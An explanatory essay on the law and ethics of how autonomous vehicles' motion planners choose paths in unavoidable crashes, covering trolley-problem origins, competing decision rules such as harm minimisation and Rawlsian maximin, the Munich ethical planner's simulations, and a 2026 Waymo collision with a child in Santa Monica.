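# Law and ethics in the crash decisions of autonomous vehicles

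## What is a crash dilemma, and how often does a car meet one?

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least in set conditions, with no human watching the road. Regulators call this software and its hardware the automated driving system, or ADS. Autonomous vehicles already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and like all traffic they sometimes crash. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what the software should do when it cannot avoid hurting someone, and about whether that decision belongs to the company that builds the car, its owner, or the state whose roads it uses.

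A car is travelling at 30 mph down a city street when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans, 8 metres ahead. On a dry road, hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so this car needs about 11 metres to stop. If it only brakes, it will hit the pedestrian at about 16 mph, even if the brakes work instantly. The software could also steer left, but a cyclist is riding in the next lane.

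A crash dilemma is a situation in which every manoeuvre open to the vehicle puts someone at risk of serious harm, and the choice of manoeuvre affects who that is. If the car could swerve into an empty lane, the driving might be hard but the moral choice would be easy. If it had no time to steer, it would have no choice to make. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair uses a somewhat narrower definition, reserving "dilemma" for cases where all the options lead to comparable harm, such as two people killed on one path and three on the other.

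### How the software picks a path

The car's software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type. It then predicts where each object may go over the next few seconds. The motion planner generates many candidate paths for the car, scores each one with a formula called a cost function, and selects the path with the lowest score. A cost function typically adds up weighted penalties for collision risk, breaking traffic rules, harsh braking and delay. The software repeats this cycle several times a second.

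The formula determines what the car does in the case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, even though the description above doesn't mention ethics. Suppose the planner has two possible paths remaining, and steering left carries a 60 percent chance of hitting the cyclist, at a higher speed because tyres have less grip for braking while they are turning the car. The figures are invented for illustration.

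| | Brake in lane | Brake and steer left |
|---|---|---|
| Person at risk | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
| Chance of a collision | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Speed at impact | 16 mph | 25 mph |
| Cost if the formula counts only the chance of a collision | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cost if the formula multiplies that chance by speed squared | 256 | 375 |

The car steers towards the cyclist if its engineer penalises all collisions equally, but hits the pedestrian if the engineer weights collisions by impact energy, which grows with the square of speed. In neither case has the engineer written down a view about pedestrians and cyclists, and they may never have thought of this street. A simple rule such as "always brake, never swerve" has the same problem, because it puts the whole risk on whoever is in front. Some developers train a neural network to propose or score the paths, so no one writes the weights by hand. The car's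 behaviour is then harder to determine from the software, but the company has still fixed it by the time of release.

Kirchmair points out that a human driver reacts within a fraction of a second, mostly without reflection, and that societies have accepted the result as something like fate. The people who program an autonomous car make the decision months earlier, when they have time to think about it. Not programming a response is also a decision, since the car will do something regardless.

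### What the trolley problem asked

Nearly every discussion of such cases borrows from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that began with a 1967 paper on abortion by the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot. To test a principle, Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. She held that negative duties (not to harm people) are stronger than positive duties (to help them). The driver kills someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict, and in Foot's view the driver may steer towards the single man.

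The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem in 1976 and returned to it in 1985, saw a difficulty for Foot's principle in a case where a bystander, rather than the driver, controls the switch. The bystander harms no one by doing nothing, so turning the trolley breaks a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, which the principle ought to forbid. Most people Thomson consulted still thought it acceptable to turn the trolley. Yet hardly anyone accepts pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop it, although the numbers killed and saved are the same. Thomson asked why people judge the two cases differently.

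Kirchmair stresses that Foot and Thomson took the verdicts as given and looked for the principle behind them. That is a different task from deciding what a machine should do, so the verdict on the bystander does not carry over to a programming rule without further argument. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, goes further and argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one.

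Lawyers have an older version of the dilemma. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether a court may punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered no. But a court judges one frightened person after the event, whereas a rule for autonomous vehicles governs a whole fleet beforehand. One can therefore excuse the motorist and still consistently refuse to program cars to make the same choice.

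### Two routes to a rule

In direct ethical programming, the maker or owner of the vehicle chooses the moral rule or moral weights that the cost function uses, and no law specifies them. For example, a Mercedes representative announced that the company's self-driving cars would put the safety of their occupants ahead of the safety of others, such as pedestrians. Kirchmair objects that companies and private individuals have no authority to make life-and-death decisions, except in emergencies where their own lives are at stake.

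The alternative is the legal route, in which engineers still write the code but take the rules for the vehicle's crash behaviour from statutes, regulations, court decisions or official guidelines. This changes whom the public can hold to account for those rules.

Legal and official texts differ in how far they bind companies. Statutes and regulations are binding, and a company that ignores them may lose its permission to sell or operate the car. Guidelines are official advice. In September 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked developers to certify that they had taken ethical considerations into account, as Iagnemma recalls in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*. Guidelines can also become law. In 2021 the German legislature enacted some but not all of the rules that an ethics commission had proposed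 four years earlier. Standards come from technical bodies, and companies follow them by choice unless a law or contract obliges them to. The best known in this field is the scale of automation from Level 0 to Level 5 published by SAE International, an association of automotive engineers. At Level 4 the system needs no human to take over, but it works only within set areas or conditions.

### How rare are these cases?

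Many people who build autonomous vehicles think the work on crash dilemmas addresses a problem that hardly exists. David Twohig, who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, took this view in August 2026. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an article in the French motoring magazine Caradisiac, reports that he considers the trolley problem a myth because an autonomous vehicle could in theory always prevent the accident. The magazine expresses doubt about this in its summary, adding "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

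Karl Iagnemma, who led the driverless-car developer Motional, argues that a driver meets a true dilemma only if the driver sees a collision coming early enough to consider another path, the only other path also leads to a fatal collision, and there is still time to take that path. Iagnemma calls this combination "vanishingly unlikely" and says such collisions never appear in the news or in court judgments.

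The reasoning is good but limited, and its appeal to news and court records is weak, because reporters and judges see who got hurt but seldom learn which other paths were open half a second earlier. Automation could also make dilemmas more common. A machine that notices danger sooner and reacts faster will more often have time to choose between victims in situations where a human would simply have crashed. Iagnemma acknowledges this objection but answers that the same advantages let the machine avoid the collision, or at least make it less severe. That seems likely to be the larger effect, but it is still a prediction about frequencies, and Iagnemma offers no count to support it.

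The best available numbers are for crashes in general. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Average human drivers would have had 93 crashes with an injured pedestrian over that distance on comparable roads, according to the company's benchmark, and Waymo's cars had seven. Waymo's cars also had 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, or about 3 instead of about 58. These are the company's own comparisons, and it lists their weak points, chiefly that many crashes by human drivers go unreported to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for all injury crashes to allow for this, but not the figure for serious ones.

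Independent research has found similar results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Even if all seven of those pedestrian crashes involved a choice between victims, Waymo's cars injured a pedestrian in a dilemma no more than about once in 39 million miles. That figure excludes dilemmas in which the car missed everyone or harmed someone other than a pedestrian.

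No published study appears to have counted crash dilemmas directly. The closest is a presentation by an NHTSA analyst, *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (Espeland, 2026). It describes how a team sorted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 by type of crash and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as stopping or turning. In each case, an automated driving system (ADS) had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. These categories don't show whether another path was open, or who was on it. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 970 Californian crash reports and, as the title suggests, were concerned as much with what the reports omit as with what they contain. To count dilemmas, a researcher would need the planner's record of the paths it rejected, not just a crash report.

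### A child in Santa Monica

A 2026 collision in Santa Monica, California, superficially resembles a textbook crash dilemma. At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to this account, five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

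Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it reached her. Slowing that much takes about three metres and 0.6 seconds at the braking rate assumed for the car on the city street.

Nothing published so far suggests that the car had to choose between victims. The NTSB mentions no second person in the car's way and no swerve that the software considered and rejected. By the NTSB's description, the queue stood to the car's left and the girl was running towards the kerb on its right, so steering right would have taken the car the way she was running. Braking was the obvious thing to do, and a rule about whom to spare would not have changed that.

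The argument since then has been about the seconds before she appeared. Waymo says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The model belongs to a line of Waymo's work, described in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), that estimates how quickly an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent. But the comparison assumes the same approach speed, so it cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going slower outside a school at drop-off time.

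NHTSA opened an investigation into this question five days after the crash. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the purpose is to find out whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the other children nearby. Federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo vehicle and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB had not named a probable cause when it published its account.

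The Santa Monica accident is a problem for the strong form of Twohig's claim, because an autonomous vehicle did get into a position where it could not prevent the accident. A defender could answer that a slower car would have stopped in time. That might be true, but a car slow enough to stop for any child who might be behind any parked vehicle would barely move on many streets, and somebody has to decide what speed is slow enough.

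### Ordinary driving already spreads risk

In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the ethics of autonomous vehicles lies more in decisions of that kind than in trolley cases. He says trolley cases rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile: the car has too little control to avoid a crash but enough to select its victim. Mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic, come up constantly. Every car with the same software handles them in the same way, so a small change in caution makes a real difference to the number of injuries across a fleet. Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases invite a moral answer where a political one is needed, because people who disagree about ethics still have to share a road. That objection favours the legal route even if one rejects his other arguments.

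A car overtaking a cyclist spreads risk among several people. If it leaves more room for the cyclist, it moves closer to the oncoming lane, which raises the risk to its own passengers and to people in approaching cars. If it waits behind the cyclist, drivers at the back of the queue may do something rash. Any position in the lane favours some people over others. Krügel, a researcher at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, calls this a continuous trolley problem and argues that a simple heuristic such as "hitting the brakes" does not remove it. In a representative German survey built around such situations, people's preferred manoeuvres differed markedly from plain collision avoidance, and many accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others.

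Crash dilemmas may still need a rule even if they are rare. Kirchmair concedes that cars will not constantly face trolley situations, but replies that millions of vehicles driving enormous distances will sooner or later meet even the most extraordinary ones. Rough arithmetic supports this. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites NHTSA's count of 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving a year. If a crash dilemma occurred once in a billion miles, Waymo's whole record to June 2026 would most likely contain none, and engineers could truthfully report that they had never seen one. A national fleet of autonomous vehicles driving 3.3 trillion miles a year would still meet about 3,300 annually.

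The true rate could be ten times lower or ten times higher, and existing data are not enough to tell which. Even at the low figure, hundreds of people a year would be harmed by a formula's choice, and their relatives would want to know who approved it. So the two positions are less opposed than they look. Himmelreich is probably right about where most of the harm lies, and a legislature that writes rules for everyday caution can also write one for the rare case.

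### What the car can know in the last second

Any rule for crash dilemmas has to use facts available to the car. In a thought experiment, those facts are given, such as that five people are in one path, one person is in the other, and anyone hit will die. A real car's planning software has to work with estimates, some of which are much better than others.

An autonomous car's sensors are best at measuring position and speed. Iagnemma describes them as keeping a continuously updated three-dimensional picture of everything around the vehicle, which is fair for anything in a clear line of sight. That picture doesn't include what is behind a solid object. In Santa Monica, the software could not respond to a child behind an SUV until part of her came into view. Blocked views also make it harder to count people. Three pedestrians in the open are easy to count, but a group walking close together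 may register as fewer people, and the number inside another car is often a guess.

Age is harder for a car to judge. Height and gait separate most small children from most adults, but a short adult and a tall twelve-year-old can look alike to a sensor, and a car can't realistically be expected to tell a person of 50 from one of 70 in half a second. An opinion piece in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International argues that cars are unlikely ever to have, or need, the understanding of people that trolley cases assume, and that the computing power would be better used to plan a safe route.

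Injury is the least certain of all. Researchers use data from past crashes to fit curves relating impact speed to the probability of serious injury. A planner can use such a curve to compute expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm likely to result. The curve gives an average over many people, but the outcome for one person also depends on the angle of impact, how the person falls and how frail they are. Severity can be hard to establish even after a crash. Waymo requests police reports to classify its own crashes as serious or not, and records the severity as unknown when it cannot obtain a report in time.

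Errors of this size can change who gets hit. In the invented example, the formula that used speed squared kept the car in its lane because steering left carried a 60 percent chance of striking the cyclist. If that estimate were 40 percent, the score for steering left would fall from 375 to 250, just under the 256 for braking in lane, and the car would steer left, toward the cyclist. A wobble by the cyclist or glare on a camera could change the estimate by that much.

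## How can a moral rule be programmed into a car directly?

A motion planner compares paths only by their scores, so an engineer who wants a car to follow a moral rule has to write the rule into the cost function. Most proposals begin with expected harm, which the planner adds up over everyone a path endangers:

*expected harm of a path = sum, over everyone at risk, of (probability of collision × severity of injury)*

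If a car has a 20 percent chance of hitting a cyclist on a given path, and half of such collisions are fatal, the risk to the cyclist adds 0.10 expected deaths to that path's score.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) applies a formula of this kind to a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane but otherwise causes a severe one. If a severe crash counts 9, a moderate one counts 5, and the bus has a 10 percent chance of returning to its lane, squeezing past scores 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. That is worse than 5, so the planner chooses the head-on crash. It would try to squeeze past only if the bus's chance of returning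 rose above 44 percent.

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, considers the probabilities the hardest part of the formula technically and the severities the hardest morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale. Governments already use such scales for other purposes. The US Department of Transportation recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one statistical death and valued an hour of personal travel at $26.44, according to *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016). A planner using these figures would treat one death as equal to about 344,000 hours of delay. This exchange rate looks grotesque when written down, but any cost function that scores both safety and progress contains one, whether or not its engineers calculated it.

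### Three rules and one crash

Calculating expected harm does not determine how to compare one person's risk with another's. For example, a car with one passenger might have a pedestrian in the lane ahead, an oncoming car with only its driver inside, and a wall beside the road. The planner has three paths left. The figures are invented and give each person's overall risk of death on each path.

| | A: brake in lane | B: swerve into the oncoming lane | C: steer into the wall |
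|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Other driver | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rule that selects it | Occupant priority | Protect the worst-off | Harm minimisation |

Harm minimisation means choosing the path with the least total harm, regardless of who is harmed. Here that is path C. If the car always took C, about 40 people would die in a hundred such crashes, all of them its own passengers, compared with 50 if it always braked and 60 if it always swerved.

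Goodall proposed introducing harm minimisation in three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would openly agree on a few principles, for example that injury is better than death and that vulnerable road users deserve protection first. The car would minimise harm within those principles, and where they conflicted or did not cover the situation, it would "brake and evade". In the second phase, a neural network would learn from people's ratings of simulated and recorded crashes, within the first-phase rules. Goodall wanted to train it on ratings rather than on drivers' behaviour because a driver may push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and the network would copy that. In the third phase, the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

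The first phase leaves much undecided. If the wall were slightly more dangerous and put the passenger's risk at 0.55, minimising total harm would favour braking, while protecting vulnerable people first would still favour hitting the wall. Goodall's fallback does not settle this, because "evade" does not specify whom the car should swerve towards.

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a different rule in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). It draws on John Rawls, a philosopher who asked what principles people would accept if they did not know their position in society. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst position. A car following this rule estimates every person's chance of survival on every path and takes the path where the lowest of those chances is highest. If two paths tie, it compares the next-lowest chances. In the example, the lowest chance of survival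 is 50 percent on path A, 70 percent on B and 60 percent on C, so the car takes path B and swerves into the oncoming lane.

An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to bear a very high risk just to lower the total. But it leads to path B, which has the most expected deaths of the three. The economist John Harsanyi raised the underlying objection against Rawls in the 1970s. He argued that people who did not know their position, and who gave each position equal odds, would minimise their average risk. Someone equally likely to be the passenger, the pedestrian or the other driver has a 13 percent risk of dying if the car takes path C and 20 percent if it takes path B. To prefer B, that person would have to give the worst position far more weight than its probability warrants. The rule also gets worse as more people become involved, since it would expose ten people to a risk of 30 percent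 each to spare one person a risk of 31 percent.

Occupant priority is the easiest of the three to program, because the planner considers only the risk to people inside the car. It selects path A, where the passenger is safe and the pedestrian has a 50% chance of dying. Goodall gives a commercial reason for the rule by asking who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the expense of the buyer's family.

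*Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes another case in which both occupant priority and harm minimisation look bad. An autonomous car is waiting at a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. A car that prioritises its occupants would pull into the next lane to save its passenger from a collision, but the driver behind may then hit the pedestrian. A harm-minimising car would stay put and absorb the impact, even if this left its passenger paralysed, because it ranks paralysis as less harmful than death. Goodall expects most people to reject that result, because the passenger has done nothing wrong and harm minimisation takes no account of fault.

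### Who sets the rule?

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor suggested giving the car a dial that runs from altruism through impartiality to egoism. The user would set the dial to decide how much the passengers' lives count against other people's. The manufacturer would build the dial and make sure the car followed the user's setting.

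In the example crash, the dial sets the number by which the planner multiplies the passenger's risk. At 1, the impartial setting, the wall scores 0.40 and the car takes path C. Above 1.25, the wall scores more than 0.50 and the car brakes into the pedestrian. No setting selects path B. A dial that weighs passengers' risk against everyone else's cannot express Leben's rule, so even someone free to choose any setting is choosing within a moral theory that someone else picked.

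Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin had defended owner choice earlier, arguing that an autonomous car acts as its owner's moral proxy. Goodall reports that they conceded a typical car buyer doesn't know enough moral philosophy to choose well. Goodall adds that people tend to leave settings alone, as they do with retirement savings plans, so the default setting could become the dominant ethical theory by accident. Robotaxis create another problem because a company owns them. If the owner sets the knob, the decision returns to the company, and if the passenger sets it, they have to make a life-and-death choice before a ten-minute ride.

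Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued against any personal setting in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They think free choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. To see how this applies to the worked crash, suppose Ann and Ben each own an autonomous car. In half of these crashes Ann is riding and Ben is the pedestrian, and in the other half they change places. An impartial car takes path C and a selfish car takes path A. Their average risks of death per crash are as follows.

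| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's car is impartial | Ann 0.20, Ben 0.20 | Ann 0.45, Ben 0 |
| Ann's car is selfish | Ann 0, Ben 0.45 | Ann 0.25, Ben 0.25 |

If Ben's car is impartial, Ann cuts her risk from 0.20 to 0 by choosing the selfish setting. If Ben's car is selfish, she cuts it from 0.45 to 0.25. Ben reasons the same way, so both choose selfish cars and face a risk of 0.25. Each would face only 0.20 if both cars were impartial, but neither driver can bring that about alone. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on everybody, and that this benefits even people who would never buy an impartial car voluntarily.

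The argument depends on Ann and Ben changing places. With these figures, anyone who is the passenger in more than five out of nine such crashes is safer if every car is selfish. Wealthy commuters who rarely walk may well be in that group, and an appeal to their own interest will not persuade them. A mandatory setting therefore also needs the fairness argument that people on foot did not agree to bear the risks of other people's cars.

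A directly programmed rule also needs enforcement. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own passengers inside complex software, where it might show up only in long-term crash statistics. The company could not advertise the bias, but its cars could still get a reputation for protecting their occupants. Goodall therefore wants testing by government or the industry itself. Much of direct ethical programming then becomes legal regulation, since the state supplies the rule and checks that companies follow it.

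### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the design of a working planner that combines several moral principles, built by researchers at the Technical University of Munich. Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in February 2023, and the code is open source.

The planner uses a neural network to predict a spread of likely positions for other road users, and from this it calculates the probability of hitting each person at each moment. It then estimates the harm of such a collision on a scale from 0 to 1, using curves that the team fitted to American crash data. The curves relate the sudden change in a person's velocity to the probability of a serious injury. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes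 by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The curve for pedestrians and cyclists is steeper because nothing protects them. The team deliberately left age and gender out of the model.

The planner multiplies the two and records the highest risk each person reaches along a path. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner may use it only if nothing better is available. In normal driving, the cost function weighs risk against comfort and progress. If no valid path remains, the planner scores risk alone.

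The maximum acceptable risk is the first of the team's five principles. The other four determine how the planner scores risk:

*risk cost = (weight 1 × average risk) + (weight 2 × inequality of risk) + (weight 3 × greatest harm) − (discount for responsibility)*

The team's Bayes principle minimises average risk, which is a form of harm minimisation. The equality principle penalises the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The maximin principle penalises the greatest harm that could befall anyone, however improbable, so it differs from Leben's rule even though both draw on Rawls. The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who create the danger themselves, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. If someone's responsibility is 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the average. The value must stay below 1 so that the planner never disregards a rule-breaker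 entirely and never gains by endangering one.

The scores below apply these terms to the worked crash. They treat every collision as certain, use risk of death in place of serious injury, and assign no responsibility to anyone. The weights in the last row, 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, come from a survey by the team.

| | A: brake in lane | B: swerve into the oncoming lane | C: steer into the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
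| Average risk | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Inequality of risk | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| Greatest harm | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Weighted score | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.243 |

The planner would swerve into the oncoming lane, by a narrow margin over the wall.

### What happened in simulation

The team ran its planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of test situations for motion planners that covers city streets, country roads and highways. It compared the results with those of a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, whose cost function has no risk term. The original tests gave all the principles equal weight. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports results with the survey weights and also tests each principle alone. The figures are the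 total estimated harm from all simulated collisions.

| Planner | The car's own occupants | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists (included in everyone else) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
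| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The combined planner caused 47 percent less harm than the standard planner, and the selfish planner caused 46 percent less. Almost all of the overall improvement therefore came from counting risk at all, not from adding ethics. The standard planner was a weak baseline because it did not count risk.

The moral principles mattered more for who got hurt. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50, and raised harm to its own occupants by 0.51. The planner that minimised average risk had the lowest total harm and protected pedestrians and cyclists nearly as well as the combined one, so on these numbers the case for adding equality and maximin to plain harm minimisation is weak.

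Geisslinger argues for combining the principles mainly by giving examples where a single principle goes wrong. Using equality alone, a car would choose certain and maximal harm to two people over a 10 percent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option is perfectly equal. Using maximin alone, it would accept a certain, fairly serious injury to avoid a remote chance of a slightly worse one. This probably also explains why maximin did almost as badly in simulation as ignoring risk altogether. Leben's rule, which takes probabilities into account, might have done better, but Geisslinger did not test it in the thesis.

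An important weakness of the simulations is that the other road users follow fixed tracks and do not react to the car, so one of them may slowly drive into its rear when a real driver would brake. The team therefore left the responsibility principle out of the tests. Many scenarios were also difficult by design, and the winning programs in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36 to 50 percent of them. The totals can be used to compare planners in hard situations, but not to predict injuries on real roads. A university press release carried by Presseportal announced road tests with a research vehicle named EDGAR.

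The limit on acceptable risk had a larger effect than the extra moral terms. A limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A tighter limit of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73, perhaps because extreme caution is dangerous when the traffic behind does not respond. In a separate demonstration, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the same car with a strict limit stayed behind the scooter. These results give some support to Himmelreich's argument that everyday caution matters more than trolley cases.

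### Critics and a newer planner

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the Munich design in the same journal. According to later engineers' summary of the criticism, some of the principles have lost their original context, and they directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The principles conflict in the worked crash, where average risk favours the wall, while equality and maximin favour the oncoming lane. A weighted sum always returns an answer, but it does not justify putting one principle above another.

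Kirchmair and Paulo want lawmakers to supply that reason in a form that software can use. "Regulation needs to talk to code", they write in a 2025 book on the subject. In *Enter Technico*, a review article from the Hamburg University of Technology, Hölzer (2025) agrees with the slogan but complains that the book only hints at how to carry it out.

The Munich team does not appear to have published a direct answer, but one could be drawn from Geisslinger's thesis, which treats conflict between the principles as a reason to combine them, because each restrains the excesses of the others. This is a fair defence of using several principles, but it does not justify any particular set of weights.

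Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, find another gap in the Munich planner. It calculates everybody's risk from what the autonomous car knows, but other people may know less. An autonomous car that overtakes through a driver's blind spot and cuts in may calculate that it is certain to miss the other vehicle, but the driver, who did not see it coming, could react badly. Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each possible collision, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. It can minimise the first (the egoistic version), the second (the altruistic version) or the average of both (the collective version).

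They simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging lanes and an American highway, and varied how well other drivers could predict the car. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the calculated risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and merged behind them. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

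This improves how a planner estimates risk to others, at least for ordinary driving. But the team had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still rudimentary. The other vehicles again did not react. Giving the two perspectives equal weight is also a moral choice, although a natural one.

### The rider with the helmet

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objects that a car programmed to minimise harm would steer towards a cyclist who wears a helmet. Suppose the car must hit one of two cyclists, and the collision would kill the one with a helmet 30 percent of the time and the one without 50 percent of the time. The car would hit the cyclist with the helmet. That cyclist would be hit because they took a precaution, which gives other cyclists a reason not to wear helmets.

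Better data would extend the problem to age and sex. Goodall cites American crash statistics in which a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same collision, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise these traits and used them to minimise deaths would aim at young men. The same logic applies when nobody is about to crash. Google described in a 2014 patent how an autonomous car between a large truck and a small car could reduce its own risk by moving away from the truck and closer to the small car, whose occupants would bear more risk because their car is small.

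Switching to Leben's rule does not help, because it also selects the rider with the helmet. Hitting that rider leaves the worst-off person with a 30 percent risk instead of 50 percent. The problem is using individual vulnerability to select a victim at all, which both rules do.

The obvious remedy is to withhold information about helmets from the car. The Munich harm model puts every pedestrian and cyclist in a single unprotected category, so wearing a helmet doesn't affect the score. But if the car chose between the two riders at random, the expected number of deaths would be 0.40 per crash rather than 0.30. Many people would accept the additional deaths to avoid penalising riders for wearing helmets, as societies accept other inefficiencies for the sake of fairness, but an engineer who claims to minimise harm should admit that this choice increases expected deaths. The remedy is also incomplete,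 because the Munich model still distinguishes people inside cars from people outside them, and so still uses vulnerability to decide who bears the risk. That distinction is easier to defend, since it protects those who bring the least danger to the road.

The objection is less urgent for now because, as Hölzer also notes, cars cannot yet reliably detect personal traits such as age. But a helmet is presumably easier to recognise than age, and a rule that is acceptable only because cameras are poor will stop being acceptable when they improve.

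### Weights that nobody voted for

The Munich survey weights come from 247 people. About 80 percent were male, most were German, and the most common age range was 20 to 30. The team recruited them largely through LinkedIn and a journal article, and asked each person nine questions about how to divide risk between two people. Their average answers gave 53.5 percent of the weight to average risk, 34.7 percent to the greatest harm and 11.7 percent to equality. Individual answers differed widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that the group does not represent the public.

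The planner's decisions can depend on small differences in these numbers. In the worked crash, with the survey weights, the car steers into the oncoming lane, which scores 0.235 against 0.243 for the wall. If five percentage points of weight move from the greatest harm to average risk, the wall scores 0.229 and the oncoming lane 0.230, so the car steers into the wall. The passenger's risk of death rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the other driver's falls from 0.30 to zero. A sample that was slightly older or had a slightly smaller share of Germans could easily have shifted the weights by that much.

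The responsibility values have even less justification, because the team left them for future research. Under plain harm minimisation, the car in the worked crash hits the wall and avoids the pedestrian. If the pedestrian was crossing illegally and the engineer sets responsibility above 0.2, the pedestrian's risk counts for less than 0.40, and the car brakes but hits the pedestrian instead. Someone would have to choose a value for jaywalking, and choosing 0.3 rather than 0.1 would give this pedestrian an even chance of dying.

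Weights taken from data are not neutral either. Goodall imagines a car that decides how much distance to keep from pedestrians based on the size of past legal settlements in each district. If injured people in poor areas settled for less because they were poor, the car would pass closer to pedestrians there, even though none of its programmers intended this.

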